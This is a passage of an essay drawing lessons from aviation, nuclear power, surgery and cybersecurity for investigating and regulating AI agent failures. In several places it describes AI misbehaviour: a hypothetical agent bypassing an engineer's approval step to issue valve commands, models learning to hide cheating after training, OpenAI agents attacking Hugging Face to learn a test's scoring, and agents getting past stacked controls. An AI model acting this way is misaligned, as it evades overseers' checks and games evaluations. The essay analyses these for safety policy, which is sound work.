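People at the airport knew about the danger before the crash. After an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. In March 2025, six weeks after the crash killed 67 people, the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of the route, which was much the same as what the working group had asked for, and this time the government acted at once.

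The board finished its investigation in January 2026 and issued 50 recommendations. The most disputed one concerns a system called ADS-B. Since 2020, most aircraft in busy American airspace have had to broadcast their position (ADS-B Out). The FAA does not require them to carry a receiver (ADS-B In), which can show pilots the aircraft nearby and sound a warning. The NTSB has favoured the receivers since 2008. The NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that, in its simulation of the crash, a receiver would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" to the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision. The helicopter crew would have had 48 seconds' warning. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations, including this one, among the failings behind the accident.

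In September 2026 the board judged the FAA's replies to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA had not indicated whether it would require the receivers. Its administrator had said in July that the agency could go ahead without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The FAA had made progress elsewhere, including reviews of helicopter routes in several cities.

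Congress had trouble agreeing too. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the receivers, but in the House the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. The NTSB had refused to support the original version, which left the requirement to a committee that would negotiate rules on "collision mitigation" technology for only some aircraft. The board said it was not familiar with such technology and wanted equipment that avoids collisions.

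By 18 November negotiators had agreed on receivers but not on the military provisions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). On 7 December four congressional committees reached a final agreement. It also narrows an exemption that had let military aircraft fly near the airport without broadcasting their position (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). A receiver is much less useful if the other aircraft isn't broadcasting. The deadline for the receivers is 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Both chambers still had to vote, and the bill would fulfil only some of the NTSB's recommendations (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*).

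If the bill passes, the receivers will become compulsory 23 years after the board first supported them. The board's persistence gave Congress a specific, tested proposal to consider after the crash, but the board could not make anyone adopt it beforehand.

### Orders that reach every aircraft

The FAA has a much faster tool for defects in the aircraft themselves, the airworthiness directive. It issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other products of the same design. The directive specifies the affected models, what their operators must do, and how soon. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that does not comply, although an operator can ask the FAA to approve another method of compliance that is equally safe. The FAA normally invites public comment before issuing a directive, but it can skip this step in an emergency.

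On 6 January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9, an emergency directive grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. The NTSB's investigation had barely begun. The directive addressed the panels but not the factory's missing paperwork.

Regulators can also use a directive to undo a bad update. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and that a recent version of the software was vulnerable. On 28 November European regulators ordered airlines to correct the problem before flying the affected aircraft again. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, most of which could be fixed by reinstalling the previous version. By 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

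This speed is possible because regulators already know which aircraft exist and who operates them, and every operator employs mechanics who must record the work. However, the tool applies only to defects. An aircraft without a traffic receiver is not defective, so the FAA would need a general rule to require one, with public comment and a cost analysis.

### Peer pressure in nuclear power

American nuclear companies took another approach after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same type of valve had stuck open and operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged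 the company to warn other plants, but it did not warn them in time.

The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. They feared that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so even well-run companies had a strong interest in how the worst-run ones behaved. This is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

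About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to watch people work for about two weeks. It rates the plant from 1 to 5, and chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. INPO also collects reports of faults and mistakes from all its members, sends out lessons from the important ones, and checks on later visits whether plants have acted on them. The companies' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating makes insurance more expensive.

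The industry's record improved greatly. In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong, but by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Over the same period, plants' output rose from less than 60 percent of the maximum to nearly 90 percent.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after 1979, and companies had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns anyway. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. The ratings are confidential, which probably makes plant staff more candid but prevents outsiders from checking whether low-rated plants improved.

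INPO's record in individual cases is mixed. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped remove people whom a regulator could not easily have removed, but only after the regulator had shut the plant. At Davis-Besse, INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors both missed the damage that leaking acid was doing to the reactor's lid. By the time workers found it in 2002, the acid had eaten a large hole in the lid, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

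AI developers have some of the same motives, since a disaster caused by one company's agents would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. That resembles INPO's event reports, but not its inspections or ratings. Inspections would be harder to arrange than they were for nuclear companies, which mostly had local monopolies in 1979. AI developers compete for the same customers, and inspectors from rival companies would see their most valuable secrets. Retired staff and outside specialists could do some of the inspecting instead.

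Insurance could also put pressure on deployers. An insurer might charge less if a company's payment system enforced its agents' spending limits. But this works only if insurers offer cover and companies need it. In 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An insurer that excluded those claims would have no reason to charge less for preventing them.

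### Spreading a fix to deployed agents

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer within hours, whereas an airworthiness directive can require mechanics to work on every aircraft in a fleet. In April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later.

Some changes depend on deployers, though. Many keep their agents on a fixed version of a model so that the agents behave predictably, and a fault in that version remains until they switch or the developer retires it. Deployers also write their own instructions and decide what their agents may do. If a deployer has given an agent so much access that it can empty a bank account, a better model may make that loss less likely but will not remove the access.

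Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it doesn't know who has copies, and many users will have modified theirs. Ordinary software has the same problem. In December 2021 programmers discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, and its maintainers released a fix within days. Almost a year later, about a third of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype, which runs the main site that distributes Log4j.

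Airworthiness directives suggest a partial answer, because they bind whoever operates the aircraft. A regulator could similarly forbid companies to let a particular model version make payments unless a separate program checks each one. This rule would reach banks and shops that use a downloaded model, though not criminals or hobbyists. The regulator would also need to know which companies to notify, so deployers in risky fields would have to register the models and versions they use.

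Updating every system at once can spread a new fault as quickly as a fix. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Retraining a model can also hide a fault instead of removing it. For example, models punished for writing about cheating have learned to cheat without mentioning it.

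Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in 2,000 runs, which is five times a day for a company with 10,000 daily runs. Retraining prevents 90 percent of these mistakes but introduces a different one that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The company now has 10.5 failures a day instead of five. It would need to try the update on about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the new mistake at least once. That would take 30 days if 1 percent of its runs used the update, or three days if 10 percent did.

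Waiting is risky if the old mistake is dangerous, so the company should immediately block the dangerous action outside the model, for example by removing the agent's permission to make that kind of payment. It should then release the retrained model gradually. It should also keep the old version available, as Airbus did, in case the new one is worse.

### Writing a usable recommendation

According to its annual report, the NTSB tries to make its recommendations "actionable, effective, and measurable". By that standard, a recommendation about an AI agent should state the finding, who must act, what they must change, how to test the result, and the deadline. The NTSB cannot enforce a deadline, but without one it is hard to show that a recipient is late.

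Suppose investigators find that the maintenance agent that nearly cut off water to 40,000 homes had software that was supposed to ask an engineer for approval, but the utility's control system would accept any command the agent sent. The vendor has sold the same arrangement to 60 utilities.

| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Human oversight was inadequate | The control system accepted a command that no engineer had approved, because only the agent's software checked for approval |
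| Addressee | The water industry | The vendor, which maintains the link between the agent and the control system at all 60 utilities |
| Change | Strengthen human control | Make the link reject commands that would cut off more than 100 homes in total within a day, unless an engineer has approved each one |
| Test | Review the system regularly | In a simulator, replay the incident and send 1,000 other unapproved commands over the limit, all of which the link must reject; then send 200 approved commands, all of which it must accept |
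| Deadline | As soon as practicable | Remove the agent's access to valves within 24 hours, and install the change at every utility within 30 days |

The words "in total" are there because the agent could otherwise cut off all 40,000 homes with 500 commands affecting 80 homes each. The test includes the approved commands because a link that rejected everything would be useless when an engineer had to isolate a burst pipe. The vendor could propose a better method, as long as that method passes the same test.

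The model's developer should get a separate recommendation to add this kind of situation to its pre-release tests, because other companies' agents use the same model and may also get around an approval step. If each recommendation goes to only one company, neither company can wait for the other to act, and an investigator can grade their replies separately.

Somebody also has to keep a list of the replies. METR and Redwood could not start one after OpenAI's July attack because their terms excluded the company's corrections. A public investigator could publish each recommendation with the reply, the grade and the test results. If the vendor refused to change the link, the 60 utilities and their insurers could read its reasons and decide whether to keep using the agent.

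## What the practices achieved, and what happened when other fields copied them

People in other fields want to copy aviation mainly because flying has become very safe. It is hard to tell how much recorders and investigations contributed, because engines, warning devices and training improved over the same years. Medicine and software security have both borrowed from aviation, and their results show some of the ways copying can go wrong.

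### Airline safety since the 1960s

Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, measures the risk of flying by asking how likely a passenger who boards a plane is to be killed. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his worldwide figures, which cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents:

| Period | Boardings for each passenger killed |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
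| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7 percent a year, enough to halve it every decade. It was 39 times lower in the last period than in the first.

Counts of accidents show the same trend. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal jet accidents fell 60 percent between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Figures for a single year are much less reliable. For 2025, Boeing counts 67 deaths on board and IATA counts 394, mainly because Boeing left out that June's Air India crash, whose cause was still undetermined.

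Some of the improvement had little to do with recorders. Werfelman (2025), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, attributes the steep fall in accidents soon after the Second World War partly to turbine engines, pressurised cabins and radar. Early jet engines were about 20 times as reliable as piston engines, according to Airport Technology, a trade publication. Before jets, engine failures caused an average of 3.5 fatal accidents a year in the United States. Boeing's figures also show a sharp fall in accidents during the first decade of jet travel, and most of that decade had passed before the NTSB opened in 1967.

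Later aircraft were safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. The third introduced electronic displays and terrain warnings, and had an 87 percent lower rate of fatal crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground than the second. In the fourth, computers stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's safe limits, and the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control was 91 percent lower than in the third. These comparisons probably overstate the effect of the designs, since newer aircraft also flew in later years and often for richer airlines. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, because it made the aircraft that flew 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. But over the past ten years, when both generations were flying under the same rules, the third had more than three times as many fatal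 accidents per flight as the fourth.

Technology accounts for only part of this, because crashes often determined which devices airlines had to install. The FAA ordered terrain warnings for large airliners within weeks of the crash of TWA flight 514 in December 1974. Congress required collision warnings in 1987, the year after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California.

One cockpit recording greatly influenced modern crew training. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. The recording showed that his crew mentioned the fuel but did not press him about it. The NTSB recommended training captains to listen and other crew members to speak up, and United soon started one of the first such courses.

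*Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) lists careful investigation as a major cause of the improvement in safety, along with better engines, warning devices, simulators and weather forecasts. Nobody appears to have calculated how much of the improvement came from investigation, and comparing regions doesn't help much. IATA found that countries had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. African countries completed 19 percent and had the highest accident rate. But a group of former Soviet states completed the most, 81 percent, and had about 12 times the accident rate of North Asia, which completed 67 percent. Regional comparisons are also hard to interpret because airlines can learn from other countries' reports, and a country that cannot afford investigators may also be unable to afford good runways.

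### The surgical checklist

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from pilots. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items that the surgical team goes through aloud, such as confirming the patient's identity and the operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent. Thousands of hospitals soon adopted the checklist or planned to.

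Ontario provided a much larger test when it began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations in 101 hospitals before the change with about 106,000 after it. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance, and complications hardly changed.

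The checklist may still have helped. The data were compatible with anything from a 20 percent cut in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, and if the small drop was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months. But a fall as steep as the one in 2009 would have meant roughly 350 fewer deaths, and a difference that large would almost certainly have shown up in the study.

Lucian Leape, a doctor and patient-safety researcher, thought many surgical teams had not really used the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his argument that staff will tick all the boxes if required to, so actual use was probably far below the 98 percent that hospitals reported. Some evidence for this comes from a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39 percent of operations.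 Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, although teams may find it easier to complete a checklist when the operation is going well. Leape also told AHRQ, the American agency for healthcare quality, that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists.

Others blamed the way Ontario introduced the list. Hospitals did not have to train their teams formally, whereas several of the studies with large benefits had combined a checklist with team training. The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t* contrasts Ontario with Scotland, where surgical death rates fell below 0.5 percent in 2011 and 2012, and suggests that a government mandate may do little unless teams change how they work. According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the WHO project, suggested that the study had too few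 operations, that the cases were too simple, and that three months was too short a wait. Too few operations and simple cases could explain why the study missed a small benefit, but not a large one. Urbach and colleagues found no significant change even among emergency patients, whose death rate was over 4 percent.

Ontario may also have had less room to improve. AHRQ noted that the province's complication rate before the checklist was already about as low as the rates earlier studies had found after hospitals adopted one.

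Or the first study may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and its surgical teams knew that researchers were watching. A 2015 trial in two Norwegian hospitals partly addressed this by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Most likely, the checklist helps when teams use it properly, but by less than the 2009 figures suggest.

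A company that requires employees to approve its agents' payments could repeat Ontario's mistake. Its records might show that somebody approved every payment, but not whether anybody read the requests. The company could test this by planting 50 requests with obvious errors, such as a misspelled supplier name, and counting how many its staff reject. If they reject 20, the approval step catches 40 percent of obvious errors.

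### Reporting and recording in hospitals

Hospitals also copied aviation's incident reports. England's national system began in 2003 and was receiving well over a million reports a year by 2016. That year, *The problem with incident reporting*, by Carl Macrae, a psychologist who had studied airline safety investigators, argued that healthcare had taken the wrong lesson from aviation. Airlines use reports to notice something surprising and then investigate it, while hospitals had concentrated on collecting as many reports as possible. Hospitals also used the number of reports to judge performance, although a ward can have a high number either because it is dangerous or because its staff report problems honestly.

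The number of reports alone makes investigation impractical. If an analyst spent 20 minutes on each of 1.5 million reports, reading them would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 300 people, without any time for visiting wards. Macrae wanted fewer reports and more inquiry into the ones that matter. In 2017, England set up a national body to investigate healthcare safety, partly in response to a proposal by Macrae and Charles Vincent, another psychologist. An agency for AI incidents would benefit from hiring its investigators before it opens its reporting website.

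Teodor Grantcharov, a surgeon in Toronto, adapted the flight recorder for the operating theatre. His "black box" combines video of the room and the inside of the patient with sound and monitor readings. In its first year at his hospital, he and his colleagues analysed 132 keyhole operations. The typical operation had 20 technical errors and eight events, such as bleeding, that could have injured the patient. Staff also heard a distracting noise, such as an alarm or a door, about 138 times in a typical operation.

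Most of these errors did no lasting harm, so an inquiry that began only after a patient's death would have missed them. The recorder is closer to the airlines' analysis of routine flights than to a crash investigation. It can also show whether a team went through its checklist, which Ontario's figures could not. But the study had no comparison group, and no trial appears to have shown that these recorders reduce deaths. After the errors are counted, somebody still has to find out which ones matter and change how the team works.

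An agent's log could be useful in the same way. A company that reads only the logs of failed runs may conclude that skipping a check caused the failures, even if its agent skips that check just as often in successful runs. The company also needs logs from a sample of ordinary runs for comparison.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Software has had much less of this than medicine. Whitby knew of no public collection of IT failures comparable to aviation's accident reports. In 2021, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board to review major cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which supporters often compared to the NTSB, started work in February 2022 with 15 members from government and industry.

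Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation that had broken into federal agencies through a software company's updates. The department assigned it the Log4j flaw instead, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds. In its first report, in July 2022, the board warned that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. In its second, in August 2023, it examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers. They had broken into large companies with simple tricks, such as persuading phone companies to transfer an employee's number to the hackers. The board recommended that companies stop relying on login codes sent by text message.

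The third report, in April 2024, showed what such a board can achieve. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers might have got the key, then learned that it lacked evidence for that explanation. It corrected its account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. A month after the report, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security.

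Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily. The board could not subpoena anyone. The department asked Congress in 2023 to give the board that power, but Congress did not. A company with more to hide, or less government business to lose, could have refused.

Several members also worked for technology companies. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stayed out of the Microsoft review because the two companies compete. This was the right decision, but a board that draws its experts from a small number of large companies will often lose some of them to conflicts of interest. The NTSB has less of this problem because its industry experts have no vote on the conclusions.

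In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was partway through an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American phone companies, and never published a report on it. Congress had never established the board in law, so the department could end its work with a memo. For a similar AI board, protection from dismissal probably matters at least as much as subpoena power, because investigations of powerful companies take months and the government may change before they finish.

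### Changing products and different designs

Aircraft stay in service for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. Boeing's list of accidents in 2025 includes one involving a 46-year-old Boeing 727. An investigator who takes a year to explain why an AI model misbehaved may find that nobody uses it any more. Even the categories for sorting incidents can go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a scheme for classifying incidents by technology had been written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, it would now put most incidents under "other".

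However, much of what investigators find still applies after the model is replaced. The utility whose control system accepted unapproved commands would still have that problem after changing models, and Uber's failure to watch its video would have been a weakness with any driving software. Investigators can also publish early findings within weeks, as Annex 13 already expects. Findings about how a particular model's training went wrong go out of date sooner, but they are still useful if the developer will train its next model in a similar way, which perhaps only the developer knows.

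Agents also differ from one another more than airliners do. An order to inspect one type of Boeing applies to every aircraft of that type. Two companies that use the same AI model may give it different instructions, tools and permissions, so a lesson from one company's failure might not apply to the other.

The Log4j flaw suggests an answer, because programs that had almost nothing else in common contained the same faulty component. If 5,000 companies built agents on five models, 1,000 on each, a flaw in one model would affect 1,000 companies. A flaw in a popular payment tool might affect 3,000, and a badly designed approval screen might affect only the company that made it. Investigators would have to identify which part failed, and companies would need a list of the parts they use. Without those lists, this objection is strong.

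### Attackers and weak incentives

Attackers may read an accident report to find out what still works, a problem that does not arise with hazards such as metal fatigue. Even in aviation, a defence against one threat can help another. Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock his captain out, then deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Airbus leaves terrorism, sabotage and suicide out of its accident statistics, so its figures are weak evidence of how well aviation copes with deliberate harm. Barnett's figures, which include attacks, also improved.

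Security researchers already know how to publish flaws safely. They tell the vendor first, wait for a fix, and withhold details that would mostly help an attacker. Many agent failures also involve no attacker, including almost half of the harmful events in the registry that Kumar and colleagues built. But agents may themselves behave like opponents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test would be scored, and a future model could learn about that test if its developer trained it on the public reports. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of published reports, even though this makes it harder for outsiders to check them.

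Airlines may invest in safety because a crash drives passengers away. The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that politicians and executives fly too, which gives powerful people a personal interest in safe aircraft. AI companies may lack that commercial incentive, because an agent that pays the wrong supplier or cuts off a town's water could harm people who never chose to use it and can't take their business elsewhere.

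But the market does less for airline safety than this suggests. Oster and colleagues describe research by the economist Ian Savage, who found that airlines seldom compete on safety because passengers cannot easily compare it and won't pay for improvements they do not notice. Studies of whether more profitable airlines are safer have had mixed results. Governments had to require many of the devices that made flying safer. Australia, for example, required voice recorders when no market for them appeared. Since these requirements worked despite weak incentives, weak incentives are a good reason to make rules for AI agents and should not lead us to expect those rules to fail.

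Large customers such as banks and hospitals could also apply pressure by refusing to buy agents from developers that won't accept a safety audit like the one IATA runs for airlines. IATA requires its members to pass the audit. In 2025, airlines on the audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for the others. Well-run airlines are probably more likely to seek the audit, so we can't attribute the whole gap to it.

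### One flaw in every copy

A design flaw in an aircraft affects every copy, as a flaw in an AI model does, but the accidents usually come one at a time. If a flaw causes an accident once in 100,000 flights, a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly four times a day would have an accident about every two months. That leaves time to ground the fleet after the first accident. If a flaw in an AI model causes a failure once in 100,000 runs, and companies run agents on that model 10 million times a day, there would be about 100 failures on the first day and about 700 by the end of a week-long investigation.

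The large number of runs also helps the developer. An aircraft manufacturer may wait years for a second example of a failure, while an AI developer would have 100 to compare by the evening and could correct every copy on its own servers at once. This works only if the early failures are small enough to survive and someone recognises that they are related. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to count one model's failure across many deployments, so 100 companies could each record the same failure as a single odd event.

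The figure of 100 a day also depends on failures being spread out at random. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, hundreds of agents reacted to the same false headline within minutes. Investigation is too slow to stop failures like that, so companies also need shared limits and gradual releases.

### Disasters too large to learn from

Aviation could learn from crashes because each one left the rest of the world able to study it. The deadliest accident, a collision between two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Ortega compares this with estimates from two other fields: about 3,000 deaths soon after the worst nuclear accident, according to a 1975 American report, and tens of millions if a dangerous pathogen escaped from a laboratory. Some experts fear that AI could contribute to disasters on the larger scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and nobody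 would accept even one of those in order to learn from it.

The usual reply is that near misses can replace disasters as a source of lessons. Operators at Davis-Besse made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island 18 months before that accident, and a United crew narrowly missed the ridge that TWA flight 514 later hit. Nuclear engineers also estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by combining the failure rates of the individual defences.

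Suppose a disaster would require an agent to get past three controls, and near-miss reports show that agents get past the first in one attempt out of 100, the second in one out of 50 and the third in one out of 200. If these failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts (100 × 50 × 200). At 10,000 attempts a day, that would happen about every 100 days. The developer can calculate this from the reports and add a fourth control or withdraw the agent before anybody is hurt.

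Like monitors that share a flaw, the controls may not fail independently, and the real risk could then be closer to one in 200 than to one in a million. A new kind of disaster might also have no near misses, or none that anyone recognised. This objection seems correct for the largest dangers, so learning from incidents cannot be the main defence against them, and developers have to show that a system is safe enough before they run it.

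### Whether accidents are inevitable

Perrow went further and argued that in some systems no amount of learning will prevent serious accidents. He developed this view after Three Mile Island and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He considered a system dangerous when it is both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He called accidents in such systems normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

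Safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts that can fail. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Two more recent examples are Boeing's nose-down software on the 737 MAX, which was meant to keep pilots out of a dangerous position, and the trading pauses that made exchange-traded funds harder to price in August 2015.

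In the same decade, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear plant and on American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a moving deck a minute or so apart. They found that these organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and treated small errors as warnings. In an emergency, decisions passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. On the carriers, even a junior sailor could stop a landing if the deck looked unsafe. Whitby notes that airlines also teach pilots to recognise their own fatigue and declare themselves unfit to fly, while programmers often work through the night before a deadline.

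These organisations had advantages that most companies lack, including generous budgets and technology they knew well. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's. The system had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many dangerous near misses in the records and signs that military organisations had played some of them down.

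The airlines' record partly supports both sides. The risk to passengers fell 39-fold even as air traffic grew and cockpits gained more software, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Perrow's view. Organisation and regulation also seem to matter a great deal. Barnett found that passengers in the group of countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the group with the best, although differences in airports and aircraft explain part of this. But Perrow claimed only that accidents could not be eliminated, not that they would become more frequent every year, and fatal crashes still happen.

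Wei and Heim apply Perrow's theory to general-purpose AI, which they consider complex enough to make severe incidents inevitable over time. For a company with thousands of agents, the theory predicts that the worst failure will come from a combination nobody tested, perhaps involving one of the company's own safeguards. Adding another monitoring agent might therefore increase the danger. It would be better to loosen the coupling, for example by holding large payments for a day or preventing agents from giving each other orders. It would also be better to keep agents out of work where a single failure would be intolerable.

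The Berkeley research predicts instead that two companies with the same model and tools could have very different records. The safer one would investigate small errors, practise stopping its agents, and let a junior employee halt them without fear of punishment. This prediction is easier to test. If deployers reported incidents along with the number of runs, researchers could compare companies that use the same model for the same kind of work. Large, lasting differences would suggest that good management can prevent most failures. If well-run companies had as many serious failures as careless ones, Perrow's advice to limit what agents can do would look much stronger.
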